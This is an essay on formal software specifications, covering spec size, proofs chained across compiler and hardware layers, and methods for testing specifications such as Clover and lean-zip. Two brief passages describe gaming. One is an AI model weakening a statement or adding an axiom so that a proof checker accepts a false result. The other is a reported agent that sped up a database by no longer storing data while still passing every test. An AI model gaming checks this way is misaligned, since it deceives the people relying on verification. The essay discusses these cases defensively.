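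Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony in the programming language Haskell. The result had several bugs, and even after Claude fixed them, the software made no progress on the test task of creating an empty code repository. A more detailed document might have helped, but the existing one was already a sixth as long as OpenAI's own implementation in Elixir. Gonzalez compares making it any longer to drawing the map in a Borges story, which is as large as the empire it shows.

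Gonzalez also doubts that more detail would be enough. The YAML data format has an extremely detailed specification and an official set of tests, yet most software that reads YAML doesn't fully conform to the specification. Writing a specification first doesn't guarantee careful thought either. Gonzalez argues that good specifications are harder to write than code, so a company that adopts them to save time is unlikely to get good ones.

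A specification can even be longer than the code. *Coding is over. But the specs still need to be written* describes a software library whose creator published 500 lines of specification and 500 lines of tests, but no code. Claude implemented it in 250 lines of Python. The essay predicts that specifications will generally be longer than the code, though one small library is weak evidence.

Hillel Wayne, who writes about formal methods, disagrees with the slogan in Gonzalez's title. In *A sufficiently comprehensive spec is not (necessarily) code*, Wayne describes a specification as a set of acceptable programs, and code as one program in that set. If someone asks for a website text box that converts miles to kilometres, the programmer still has to decide whether to multiply by 1.6 or 1.609. If the person would be happy with either, the request is already sufficient. A specification therefore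 only has to cover what the person cares about, which may be far less than the programmer has to decide. Wayne does agree that programmers will still have work, because other people have rarely managed to write in formal languages.

I find it useful to separate precision from detail here.

The one-line specification of sorting is precise but allows any sorting method. Symphony's retry formula is also precise, but it fixes a detail that many users wouldn't care about. Someone who only wants to avoid overloading a server could instead require that the wait never get shorter after a failure and never exceed five minutes. This requirement is just as precise and lets the programmer choose the formula.

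Symphony's SPEC.md is also informal prose, much of it about mechanisms, so no tool can prove that a program meets it. Gonzalez likens it to pseudocode. Chlipala doesn't consider pseudocode a specification, because it usually relies on natural language to explain important behaviour. Both could therefore agree that SPEC.md is a poor specification, but its faults are little evidence of how long a formal one would have to be. Even SPEC.md is much shorter than the program. A commenter in a Lobsters thread on *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* counted 3,388 lines of documentation and 16,063 lines of Elixir in Symphony's repository.

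The failed Haskell version was a single attempt with an early 2026 model, and Codex has built Symphony in TypeScript, Python and Rust. Informal documents can work for larger programs too. *Sharpen the Spec, Cut the Code* (2025) reports that AI models generated a complete file system from structured specifications that were not strictly formal. A separate AI agent looked for errors in the code and sent it back for correction, which is a useful check but much weaker than a proof.

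### Which software has a large gap

Gonzalez's argument is strongest for business rules. *The Spec-Code Gap* gives the example of calculating the price of an order. Someone has to decide whether to subtract discounts before or after tax. With a price of 100, a discount of 10 and a tax of 25%, subtracting the discount first gives a total of 112.50, while adding the tax first gives 115. Rounding and shipping need decisions too. The customer can see the result of each decision, so the specification has to include them all, and the code may need only a line for each.

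In cryptography, a specification can be much shorter than the program. Many encryption programs multiply large numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime, such as 2²⁵⁵ − 19. That description is a nearly complete specification of the operation. Fast code splits each number into pieces that fit in the processor's registers, multiplies the pieces separately and delays carrying digits between them for as long as possible, but it must give the same answer as the schoolbook method.

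The central requirement for compression is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. The specification also needs a requirement on size, since a program that merely copies its input would meet the first. The compressor can then use any method to find repeated passages. A decompressor for an existing format allows fewer choices, because its specification must define the format, and the code mostly follows that definition.

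The table compares some measured sizes. The percentages are rough because a line of Python and a line of C don't express the same amount of logic.

| Software | Specification | Program | Specification as a share of the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperkernel, a small operating system kernel | 1,067 lines | 7,419 lines | 14% |
| Yxv6, a file system | 250 lines | 1,500 lines | 17% |
| Symphony (informal documentation) | 3,388 lines | 16,063 lines | 21% |
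| Back end of the CompCert compiler | about 3,700 lines | about 5,200 lines | 71% |
| Prototype of the Tokeneer access-control system | 1 | about 1.3 | 77% |
| Library published without code (informal) | 500 lines | 250 lines | 200% |

The compiler's percentage is high because its specifications include language definitions. The main requirement, that the compiled program must behave as the original program allows, is short, but it has no precise meaning until both languages are defined. In *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), specifications make up 10% of the development and the compiler itself 14%. Most of the specifications define languages, including intermediate ones that people who only use the compiler don't need to read. A compiler with more optimizations could keep the same definitions, so its percentage would be lower.

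Tokeneer controls who may enter a secure area, and its specification consists largely of rules. According to *An Automatically Verified Prototype of the Tokeneer ID Station Specification* (2020), the prototype has about 30% more lines than the specification and is more than twice as large in kilobytes. The prototype's language is based on sets, much like the specification's, so a version in an ordinary programming language would probably be longer.

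Some published ratios combine specifications with proofs, which makes specifications look longer than they are. *Case studies of development of verified programs with Dafny for accessibility assessment* (2023) reports an average of 1.14 lines of specification and proof for each line of code and tests. The ratio ranged from 0.27 in the simplest case to 4.31 in the most complex.

Language definitions are long because programmers can observe almost everything they define. A commenter in the Lobsters thread describes the JavaScript standard as so detailed that several projects have tried to derive a working interpreter from it, with some success. But the standard omits how to reclaim unused memory, and it describes lookup tables as plain lists, which would be too slow in practice. The standard is close to being a simple interpreter, but it is much simpler than the code of a fast engine such as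 Google's V8.

User interfaces may be the hardest case. One commenter on Hacker News asked how anyone would formally specify one. Users see the layout, the wording and the response to every click, so a complete specification can leave out very little. The programmer who recommended file systems as an easy case thinks that formal specifications stop helping when an interface gets too big, but that it is easier to specify what must never happen. Even if a payroll application has hundreds of screens, one sentence can require that none of them show an employee a colleague's salary.

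## How proofs across layers expose errors in the specifications between them

Even a short specification usually depends on much longer ones underneath it. A proof that a payroll program written in C pays every employee correctly, for example, relies on a definition of what C programs do. A compiler then turns the program into machine code, which has its own definition, and the processor might not follow that definition. Adam Chlipala points out in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* that the definition of a popular programming language can be as long as a book, while the specification of an important program with a narrow purpose may need only a page. An error in the language definition could make the proof about the program worthless.

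Chlipala's answer is to prove the compiler and the processor correct as well. If all the proofs can be combined into one, nobody has to trust the definitions of C and the machine language, however long they are.

### Specifications with proofs on both sides

This idea was central to DeepSpec, a five-year, $10 million research project at MIT, Penn, Princeton and Yale. By 2016 researchers had verified a C compiler, several operating system kernels and various cryptographic programs. Appel, Pierce and colleagues (2016), in *The Science of Deep Specification*, call these results individually impressive but disconnected. To connect them, the project wanted formal specifications with three further qualities:

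- A rich specification describes complex behaviour in detail.
- A live specification has a machine-checked connection to the actual code.
- A two-sided specification has such a connection both to the component that provides it and to the components that rely on it.

A prose manual can be rich, but it is neither formal nor live. The one-line specification of sorting is formal. It becomes live when someone proves that a sorting program meets it, and two-sided when another program's proof relies on it.

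Proving that code is correct when it relies on a specification can reveal mistakes in the specification that proving its implementation correct can't. For example, a program can meet an incomplete sorting specification by always returning an empty list. Suppose someone writes a program that finds the median of a list by sorting it and taking the middle item, and tries to prove it correct from that specification. The proof gets stuck because the specification allows the sorted list to be empty, and an empty list has no middle item.

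Microsoft Research's *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) applies the same idea on a small scale, using short test proofs in place of the second program. A test for sorting might prove, from the specification alone, that sorting 3, 1, 2 gives 1, 2, 3. Microsoft used these tests to find and automatically fix gaps in the specifications of AutoCLRS, a project in which AI agents formalize a standard algorithms textbook.

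DeepSpec had a practical reason to worry about one-sided specifications. CompCert, the verified C compiler, guarantees that compiled programs follow a particular definition of C. CertiKOS, a verified operating system from Yale, is written in C, so its proof also needs a definition of C. According to DeepSpec's website, CertiKOS might need features that CompCert's definition didn't provide, and only joining CertiKOS and CompCert would show where the definition needed work.

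### How the middle definitions drop out

Take a one-line C program in which `next()` returns 1 the first time it runs and 2 the second time:

    print(next() + 3 * next());

C leaves the order of the two calls to the compiler. If the left call runs first, the program prints 1 + 3 × 2 = 7. If the right call runs first, it prints 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. Suppose the application's specification requires only that the program print a prime number, so either result is acceptable.

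Three proofs connect this requirement to the hardware:

- The processor's designers prove that the machine-language definition allows everything the circuit can do when it runs a piece of machine code.
- The compiler's developers prove that the definition of C allows, for the source program, everything that the machine-language definition allows for the compiled code.
- The application's developers prove that the application's specification allows everything that the definition of C allows for their program.

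The first two proofs cover all programs, so only the third has to be written anew for each application. Together, the proofs form a chain. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on its left is also in the set on its right:

    Circuit(code) ⊆ Machine(code) ⊆ C(source) ⊆ Application

If the compiler runs the left call first, the sets of possible outputs are:

    {7} ⊆ {7} ⊆ {5, 7} ⊆ {2, 3, 5, 7, 11, ...}

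It follows that Circuit(code) ⊆ Application, which means that the circuit prints a prime number. This final theorem refers to the circuit, the machine code and the application's specification. The definitions of C and the machine language were used only as steps in the proof, so readers don't need them to know what the theorem guarantees.

Suppose the definition of C contains a mistake that affects this program. The correct definition allows the outputs 5 and 7. The table shows what happens with three incorrect definitions.

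| Outputs the incorrect definition allows | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5 | The compiler's proof fails, because the compiled program prints 7 |
| 5, 6, 7 | The application's proof fails, because 6 isn't prime |
| 5, 7, 11 | Both proofs succeed, and the program still prints a prime number |

The first definition is too strong, because it rules out something the compiler's code does. The second is too weak, because the application's developers can't show that their program is right for every output the definition allows. The third is also wrong, since no C compiler should make this program print 11, but the mistake doesn't affect the final theorem.

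When a proof fails, people still have to find out why. The definition may be wrong, the compiler or the application may have a bug, or everything may be right and the author hasn't found the proof yet.

Shared mistakes make a long top-level specification unreliable, but they do much less harm in the specifications between layers. Suppose the people who wrote the C definition and the compiler all believe that C rounds the result of a division up, when it should drop the fraction. The compiler then produces code that rounds up, and its proof succeeds because the C definition contains the same mistake. If the payroll program relies on the correct rule, its proof fails. If the payroll programmer also believes that C rounds up, the program is written for the division that the machine actually performs, so employees still get the pay that the payroll specification requires.

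The chain also limits what an AI model can gain by quietly weakening a statement to make it easier to prove. A weaker definition of C makes the compiler's proof easier but the application's proof harder. To get a false result past the proof checker, the model would have to change the top or bottom of the chain or add an axiom. People can look for all three changes, and proof assistants can list the axioms that a theorem depends on.

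### Reading element 101 of 100

The chain holds only if the compiler's proof and the application's proof use the same definition of C. Chlipala illustrates the danger with a program that tries to read the 101st element of a sequence of 100. In C this is undefined behaviour, which means the program may do anything from then on. Compilers can't determine in general whether a program will ever read past the end of a sequence, so C lets them assume it won't, for the sake of speed.

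Suppose that the application's developers used a different definition, in which such a read returns a safe default value of 0. Their program controls a door and looks up the permission level of visitor number i in a list of 100:

    level = permission[i]
    if i > 100: stop
    if level > 0: open the door

Under the developers' definition, visitor 101 gets level 0 and the second line stops the program. They can prove that the door stays closed.

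The compiler uses the other definition. Since the first line reads element i, the compiler may assume that i is at most 100. The check on the second line is redundant under that assumption, so the compiler removes it to save time. When visitor 101 arrives, the program reads whatever is in memory after the list and opens the door if that value is 7.

Both proofs are valid, and a proof checker would accept each of them. The compiler's proof shows that the compiled code does only what the compiler's definition of C allows, but after an undefined read that definition allows everything, including an open door. The application's proof concerns a different definition. Nothing connects the two:

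    Machine(code) ⊆ C₁(source)        C₂(source) ⊆ Application

Joining the proofs requires a proof that C₁(source) ⊆ C₂(source), which is false for this program, so trying to join them exposes the mismatch. If both teams adopt the compiler's definition, the application's proof fails at the first line, and the developers can fix the program by moving the check above the read. If they adopt the application's definition, the compiler's proof fails, and the compiler has to keep the check and make reads past the end return 0, which may slow programs down.

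CompCert's theorem covers only programs that never do anything undefined, which its developer, Xavier Leroy, calls "safe" in *A formally verified compiler back-end*. So whoever writes the application has to prove that it is safe.

### Systems with joined proofs

The table shows which specifications people must still trust in five projects, and which ones drop out.

| Project | Top | Drops out | Bottom |
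|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert back end (2009) | Definition of a simple C-like language | Intermediate languages | Definition of PowerPC assembly code |
| Lightbulb (2021) | When the light may switch on or off | Programming language, machine language | Definition of a hardware design language |
| Garage-door opener (2024) | Responses to network messages | Internal interfaces of the software | Definition of RISC-V machine code |
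| Granite with an encryption program (2026) | Timing doesn't depend on secrets | Contract between hardware and software | Circuit language, model of memory |
| xv6 kernel (2026) | What appears on the console | Specifications of kernel functions | Models of the processor, memory and devices |

CompCert chains proofs together within a single program. Its back end translates code through six intermediate languages, and each translation step has its own proof. Together, these proofs establish a theorem about the whole back end. The development, including the proofs, is roughly 37,000 lines long. Leroy and colleagues had been working on CompCert for four years when the paper appeared.

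Leroy considered a weaker theorem that would have covered only one application's specification at a time. Under that theorem, if the specification asked for a prime number, the compiler could turn a program that prints 7 into one that prints 11. The weaker theorem would allow more optimizations, but a change to the specification could force the compiler's developers to redo its proof. The developers instead chose a theorem that works for every specification that rules out undefined behaviour.

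Testing with random programs supports this. Pierce (2019), a later talk also called *The Science of Deep Specification*, quotes John Regehr, whose team at the University of Utah tested C compilers this way. The team spent about six years of processor time on CompCert and found none of the middle-stage bugs it had found in every other compiler it tested.

DeepSpec hoped to go much further, with what Pierce calls a "single QED" for a web server, its operating system, the compiler and the processor. The planned theorem began with the bits in memory and the connections between transistors, and ended with the server's behaviour as seen over the network. An early step was a server that stores one message and swaps it for the next one a client sends. Its proof, described in *From C to Interaction Trees* (2018), stopped at the interface to the CertiKOS operating system and used axioms to describe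 the system's behaviour, so the interface remained in the trusted base. Axioms are also riskier than a definition backed by a proof, because contradictory axioms can be used to prove anything, and without a proof about the operating system, there is no failed proof to expose the contradiction.

Three years later, a project at MIT joined all the layers for a much simpler device, a lightbulb switched on and off over the internet. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) combined the application, device drivers, compiler and processor into one mathematical object in Coq and proved that the whole system works correctly. They describe this as the first such proof for a realistic embedded system, because earlier projects used invented, simplified instruction sets or unrealistic input and output. The processor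 ran on a reconfigurable chip.

The machine language was RISC-V, an open standard that many companies use. Bourgeat, Clester and colleagues (2021) had written a two-sided formal definition of it, meaning that it works both for proofs about machine code and for proofs about processor designs.

A proof that joins the compiler to the processor can't show that their shared definition of RISC-V matches the one everyone else uses. The lightbulb would still work if both followed the same nonstandard definition. Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) tested for this in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* by first building the lightbulb from mainstream parts, then separately replacing the hardware and the software with verified versions. The verified software worked with a mainstream processor, and the verified processor worked with mainstream software.

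The garage-door opener does more than the lightbulb, but its proof covers fewer layers. The opener opens or closes a door only for the owner of a secret cryptographic key. *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) states the opener's specification in terms of machine code, network packets and the mathematics of elliptic curves. The theorem also bounds the program's memory use. The proof stops at machine code, so people have to trust the definition of RISC-V, which they don't have to do for the lightbulb.

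The team used methods ranging from computer algebra to proofs written by hand for different parts. These fit together because the team defined and justified all of them within Coq. People can therefore check the final theorem without understanding the internal interfaces or trusting the tools.

### A mistake in the contract for a processor

Granite offers the clearest example of a joined proof exposing a real mistake. It deals with secrets that leak through timing. For example, a multiplication circuit might finish early when one of the numbers is zero. If that number is part of a secret key, anyone who can measure the delay learns something about the key. An ordinary definition of a machine language can't prevent this because it doesn't specify how long instructions take.

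*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) therefore presents a contract that also lists what the timing of each instruction may reveal. An addition must reveal nothing, but a multiplication may reveal whether either number is zero. A conditional jump may reveal whether the program jumps, and a memory read may reveal the address. The contract is about 700 lines long and covers a small part of RISC-V.

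The hardware proof shows that the timing of the processor's outputs is a function of public data and the items on this list. The software proof shows that, for a particular program, the items are the same whatever the secret is. In symbols, with g for the function:

    hardware:   timing(secret) = g(public data, list(secret))
    software:   list(secret A) = list(secret B)
    therefore:  timing(secret A) = timing(secret B)

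The conclusion doesn't mention the contract's list. If the list left out something that affects the timing, no such function g would exist and the hardware proof would fail. If it included too much, the software proof would fail. For instance, if the contract said that an addition reveals its inputs, the software proof would fail for a program that adds secret numbers.

The first of these happened when Lau and colleagues initially left out a register called `mtvec`, which holds the address that the processor jumps to when a device interrupts it. If a program writes a secret value there, the secret determines which code runs after an interrupt, and that can affect the timing. A secret written to the register that controls which interrupts can occur can also affect the timing. The hardware proof couldn't succeed until the team added both kinds of write to the list. Software that relies on the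 contract now has to keep secrets out of both registers.

Earlier researchers had verified software against a similar list for RISC-V and missed this. That specification had a proof only on the software side, and Lau and colleagues explain that reasoning about instructions alone doesn't force anyone to consider the question.

The team applied the method to Salsa20, an encryption program, on a four-stage processor. They spent about two days writing a tool that checks whether the timing of machine code can reveal secrets, and proving the tool correct. Salsa20 passed the check in under a second. The tool checks machine code, so the result doesn't depend on the compiler.

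The contract also needed few changes when the design changed. Adding a circuit that predicts which way a program will jump took less than a day and didn't change the contract. A processor with a quite different structure needed a new proof, but the contract stayed essentially the same. But adding interrupts required changes to both the contract and the proof.

### What people still have to trust

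Extending a proof downwards replaces one trusted definition with another. If a project verifies only its application, people have to trust the definition of C. If it also verifies the compiler, they trust the definition of the machine language instead, and if it verifies the processor too, they trust the definition of the language engineers use to describe circuits. This is an improvement if the new definition is simpler or has been checked more. In Granite, people also have to trust a 200-line translator that turns the circuit into a standard hardware language. Lau and colleagues wanted to verify the translator but knew of no adequate formal definition of that language to verify it against. They also rely on an unproved model of memory.

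Errors do occur in the bottom specification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 13 bugs while verifying the xv6 kernel. Eleven were in the kernel, one was in software that translates hardware models into Lean, and one was in the official RISC-V model, which was the bottom of their chain. They noticed and fixed the error in the RISC-V model, but a joined proof doesn't guarantee that someone will, because there is no lower proof for such an error to break.

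Errors in the top specification are at least as serious. *IronSpec* (2024) presents methods for testing specifications and reports ten specification bugs in six real systems that their developers had already verified, with at least one bug in each system. A middle specification gets a second test from the layer above it, but the top specification has no layer above it, so it has to be checked against what people want.

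Requiring a common proof system is a practical obstacle, because teams often verify different layers with different tools. Pierce's plan for the web server included two versions of the operating system's interface, one in the style of the CertiKOS proof and one in the style used to verify C programs. It also had two versions of the RISC-V definition, with different models of memory. Each pair needed another proof that the two versions agree. AI may make this obstacle easier to overcome. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their whole development, about 1.6 million lines, from Rocq to Lean.

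Kaashoek and Zeldovich's project also shows how much work people still do on the middle layers. Claude Code helped write the proofs and the specifications of the kernel's functions, but both researchers were heavily involved in designing the layers, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the text of their paper. The project took 102 days. People don't have to check that a middle specification is right, but a badly chosen one can make the proofs too hard to finish.

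A joined proof also exposes only errors that affect its final theorem, and Chlipala notes that the middle specifications may still be wrong in other ways. The xv6 theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't require it to print anything, so every proof could still succeed if a kernel function's specification wrongly allowed the function to wait forever. Kaashoek and Zeldovich checked that the system produces output by running it, not by proof. CompCert's theorem has a similar gap, since a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Granite's theorem covers timing but not power consumption, from which an attacker with physical access might also learn a secret.

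A specification between two layers may be good enough to prove one theorem but not the next. Pierce reports that the seL4 team later spent about four person-years verifying a tool for setting up secure configurations, including 1.5 person-years revising the kernel's existing specification and proof.

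## How independent statements about one component test each other

A specification with no layer above it can still be tested before anyone relies on it. People can write several statements about the same component from different angles and check whether they agree, though statements that agree may still share a mistake.

### Accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct behaviour and complete if it rejects every incorrect one. Neither property is worth much alone, because a specification that accepts everything is sound and one that rejects everything is complete.

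No tool can read what people consider correct, so Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, measures both qualities with tests. A specification is sound on a set of tests if it accepts every pair of input and expected output. To measure completeness, a tool alters the output of each test in up to five ways and counts how often the specification rejects the result:

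    completeness score = altered pairs rejected / altered pairs tried

The program doesn't have to exist yet. Lahiri's tool gives Dafny a dummy program that only returns the output in question, and Dafny checks whether that program meets the specification for that input.

One of Lahiri's examples is a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote this specification, in which `=>` means "if the left side is true, so is the right side":

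    for every x:  x in result  =>  x in A and x in B
    no item appears twice in result

If A is 3, 4, 5, 6 and B is 5, 7, 4, 10, the common elements are 4 and 5. The table shows which results the specification accepts, and what changes if `<=>` ("if and only if") replaces the one-way arrow.

| Result | With `=>` | With `<=>` |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | accepts | accepts |
| 5, 4 | accepts | accepts |
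| 6 | rejects | rejects |
| 4 | accepts | rejects |
| 5 | accepts | rejects |
| empty list | accepts | rejects |

The one-way arrow requires every item in the result to be a common element, but it doesn't require every common element to be in the result. A function that always returns an empty list therefore meets the specification. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but it scored only 0.6 for completeness because it accepted results containing only 4 or only 5.

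Lahiri managed to check 64 of the 153 specifications in this collection and found at least two more that reviewers had overrated. One was for a function that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so returning a billion would satisfy it for most lists.

A specification without a gap can still get a low completeness score, because an alteration can produce another right answer, such as 5, 4 instead of 4, 5, which a good specification should accept. A soundness check can also fail because the test is wrong. In one case, whoever copied the tests had written 25 instead of 125 for the cube of 5.

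*MutDafny* (2025) introduces an error into the program instead of altering the output. If Dafny still accepts the program, the specification is too weak to detect that error. The reviewer in the CPython project similarly asked whether each theorem was too weak to detect errors.

Tests are most useful when they come from a different source than the specification. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) describes cases where Dafny verified programs against wrong AI-written postconditions, and separate tests then exposed the errors. But if the same person misreads a request to remove duplicates and writes both the tests and the specification, the two will agree and the tests won't reveal the mistake.

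### Three statements about a compression program

A compression program has two halves, `compress` and `decompress`. Three statements cover much of what users want from it:

- **Round trip:** decompressing a compressed file returns the original.
- **Format:** `compress` produces only files that the standard allows, and `decompress` reads every such file as the standard prescribes.
- **Size:** a file of a million identical bytes compresses to fewer than 10,000 bytes.

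Each wrong program in the table satisfies at least one of these statements, but none satisfies all three.

| Wrong program | Round trip | Format | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its input unchanged in both directions | holds | fails | fails |
| Writes and reads certain codes backwards | holds | fails | holds |
| Stores the data uncompressed in a valid file | holds | holds | fails |
| Always produces a valid file with nothing in it | fails | holds | holds |

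A programmer who misread the standard and then wrote both halves could produce the second program. The round-trip statement compares the halves only with each other, so it misses a mistake they share. The format statement exposes the mistake because it compares each half with the standard.

The third program satisfies the format statement because DEFLATE, the compression method in ZIP and gzip files, allows uncompressed blocks. These blocks are necessary because some data can't be made smaller.

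The size statement is the hardest to get right. Requiring every file to get shorter would contradict the round trip. There are four two-bit files (00, 01, 10 and 11) but only three shorter ones (0, 1 and the empty file), so at least two of the four would compress to the same file, and `decompress` couldn't return both originals. Anyone who tried to prove both statements about one program would fail, and could discover that the size requirement was unsound. The weaker requirement in the list is achievable, but it allows a program that compresses nothing except repeated bytes. A real project would need more requirements or measurements on typical files.

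The format statement is short but relies on a long definition, because someone has to translate the standard into formal language. Senjak (2018) did this for DEFLATE in Coq, tested the result, and proved that a compression algorithm was the inverse of decompression. *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, by a programmer who wrote a decompressor from the standards document alone, discusses cases that the standard doesn't settle. A formal version has to choose a behaviour in such cases or leave the choice open. If the formal version misstates the standard and both halves of the program follow it, all three statements can hold while other software can't read the files. Exchanging files with that software would expose the mistake.

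### What the lean-zip proofs cover

The best-known recent example is lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used C library zlib. According to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Claude wrote both the code and the proofs with minimal human guidance. The main theorem, the round trip, is that compressing any data under one gigabyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original.

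The one-gigabyte limit came from the way Claude built the proof. In a newer version of the theorem, from a June presentation by Lean (2026), the caller chooses a maximum output size, and the theorem holds for any data that fits within it.

This theorem doesn't refer to the standard or require the output to be small. One of zlib's compression levels is designed to store data uncompressed. Claude's version also passed zlib's existing tests, which is separate evidence that it behaves like the original.

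The theorem also doesn't cover files that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, such as damaged or malicious ones. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip with such files. Claude ran more than 105 million fuzz tests and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside the proofs. The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems, and a 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes made it run out of memory. The other bug was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, which is part of the trusted base of every Lean program.

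The round-trip proof has also helped with optimization. Lorica (2026) reports in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* that AI agents repeatedly changed lean-zip to make it faster, and Lean checked the proof after each change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust library, though some other libraries were faster than both.

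An agent told to make a compressor faster while preserving only the round trip could stop compressing. Lorica mentions a real case of this kind, in which an agent made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the result passed every test. Anyone who gives an agent this task should therefore measure the size of the output as well as the speed.

Short statements can also describe a single part of a program. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) presents a decompressor for Zstandard, a newer compression format. It uses a table of numbered states. Each state stands for a symbol, such as a letter, and leads to a range of possible next states. The next few bits of the file determine which state in the range comes next. AI models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of the function that builds the table:

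1. The table has the right number of states.
2. Each symbol has the right number of states.
3. No state leads outside the table.
4. For each symbol and each possible next state, exactly one of the symbol's states leads there.

In an example with states 0 to 15, the symbol B has five states, which lead to the ranges 0–1, 2–3, 4–7, 8–11 and 12–15. If a bug makes the last of these states lead to 8–11 instead, the first three properties still hold, but the fourth fails because two of B's states now lead to 8 and none leads to 12.

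All four properties would still hold if a bug shuffled the rows of the table, since none of them specifies the row order. The decompressor would then turn ordinary Zstandard files into nonsense. The standard includes three sample tables, and comparing the function's output with them would reveal the error.

### Comparing code, annotations and a description

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *Clover*, compare three accounts of the same function, namely its code, its formal annotations (preconditions and postconditions) and a description in English. Clover accepts the function only if it passes six checks:

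1. Dafny proves that the code meets the annotations.
2. GPT-4 writes new code from the annotations alone, and the new code gives the same outputs as the original on five inputs.
3. GPT-4 writes new code from the description alone, and it passes the same comparison.
4. GPT-4 writes new annotations from the description alone, and Dafny proves them equivalent to the originals.
5. GPT-4 writes a new description from the annotations alone, and judges in a separate call that it means the same as the original.
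6. GPT-4 writes a new description from the code alone, and judges it in the same way.

Suppose a function is described as returning the largest number in a list, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. Correct code passes the first check. But when GPT-4 writes annotations from the description, it will probably also require the result to be in the list. Dafny can't prove this from the original postcondition, so the fourth check fails and shows that the postcondition is incomplete.

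Sun and colleagues tried Clover on 60 textbook programs. They also made four incorrect variants of each program by changing the description, the annotations or the code, sometimes two at once. Dafny alone would have accepted every variant.

| Programs | Accepted with one attempt per check | Accepted with ten attempts per check |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct | 45 (75%) | 52 (87%) |
| 240 incorrect | 0 | 0 |

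The fourth check was the most effective. With one attempt, it rejected all 60 variants in which only the annotations were too weak. When the description was too weak in the same way, it rejected 44 of 60, and other checks caught the rest.

A rejection doesn't always mean the function is wrong. Most of the correct programs that failed did so because GPT-4 made mistakes in Dafny's syntax, which newer models may make less often. Clover rejected nine of 33 programs from another collection, and six of those nine were wrong.

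Sun and colleagues didn't test functions in which all three accounts are wrong in the same way, reasoning that such a function is a correct solution to a different problem. But a model produces exactly this if it misunderstands a request and then writes all three accounts. If a user wants every repeated number gone and the model writes code, annotations and a description for keeping one copy of each, Clover would probably accept them. A vague description creates a similar risk, because GPT-4 does all the rewriting and may interpret "remove duplicates" the same way every time. Clover requires a description that allows only one output for each input, but someone has to notice when a description allows more.

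### Two formal versions of the same text

Two authors can also formalize the same request separately and then try to prove their specifications equivalent. If the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first, the first is stricter. For example, the common-elements specification with `<=>` implies the one with `=>`. If neither implies the other, each allows something that the other forbids. But a proof attempt can also fail because the prover missed a proof that exists.

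*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared human and AI specifications for 29 problems where both had passed a validation step. The two specifications were provably equivalent for nine problems. The equivalence proof succeeded in only one direction for three problems and failed in both directions for the other 17.

In *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, Maji (2026) tested how often AI models agree on the meaning of rules for who may join a clinical trial, such as limits on age or weight. One model wrote the rules as a formula in Dafny. Another model, without seeing the formula, wrote a program to decide whether a patient is eligible. Dafny then checked whether the program and the formula gave the same answer for every possible patient.

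In a preliminary test, Maji gave both models the same list of conditions, already extracted from the text. The program matched the formula on the first attempt for 50 of 52 documents. This is weak evidence that the conditions were right, because the models could not read the text differently. When two copies of GPT-4.1-mini each read the original text, they agreed on only 59% of documents. Two newer models, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed on 34%.

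Some of this disagreement arises because one model was told to give a literal reading and the other to give the intended meaning. The models also had only one attempt and were not the strongest available. Stronger models with identical instructions might agree much more often.

Agreement fell sharply as the number of conditions rose. The second column shows the results for the two copies of GPT-4.1-mini. The third column shows my estimates for two, five and nine conditions, assuming the models differ on one condition in nine.

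| Conditions in the formula | Observed agreement | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 79% | 79% |
| 4–7 | 53% | 55% |
| 8 or more | 15% | 35% |

The last group has only 13 documents, so its percentage is rough. But even a modest rate of disagreement makes it unlikely that two long specifications will match completely, which is a reason to compare them one condition at a time. A person can then trace a mismatch to the exact phrase that caused it, such as "over 18", which may or may not include people who are 18.

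Agreement doesn't show that a reading is right, and it is weaker evidence when errors tend to occur together, as the correlation formula implies. The statements also have to be written independently. In one of Maji's cases, a model found no numerical conditions in the text and wrote a program that just called the other model's formula. Dafny accepted it because the check compared the formula with itself.

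One of the two specifications can be a program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends writing a slow program that is obviously correct and then proving that a fast one is equivalent to it. This exposes mistakes in the optimizations but not mistakes about what the program should do.

### Whether the specification determines the output

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) compares a specification with the code in both directions. Dafny first tries to prove that the code meets the specification, then that any output the specification allows is the one the code produces. A function earns the paper's "equivalence score" only if both proofs succeed.

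Suppose a function returns the larger of two numbers, a and b. The table shows which results, m, each of three specifications allows when a is 3 and b is 5.

| Specification | Allowed results |
|---|---|
| m ≥ a | 3, 4, 5, 6, ... |
| m ≥ a and m ≥ b | 5, 6, 7, ... |
| m ≥ a, m ≥ b, and m is either a or b | 5 |

The code returns 5, so it meets all three specifications. Only the third earns the equivalence score, because the others also allow wrong results.

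This test found problems in specifications that people had treated as correct. Zeng and colleagues report nine faulty examples in a collection of 50 expert-written programs, beyond those Clover had found. Only 61% of the programs in Clover's own collection earned the equivalence score.

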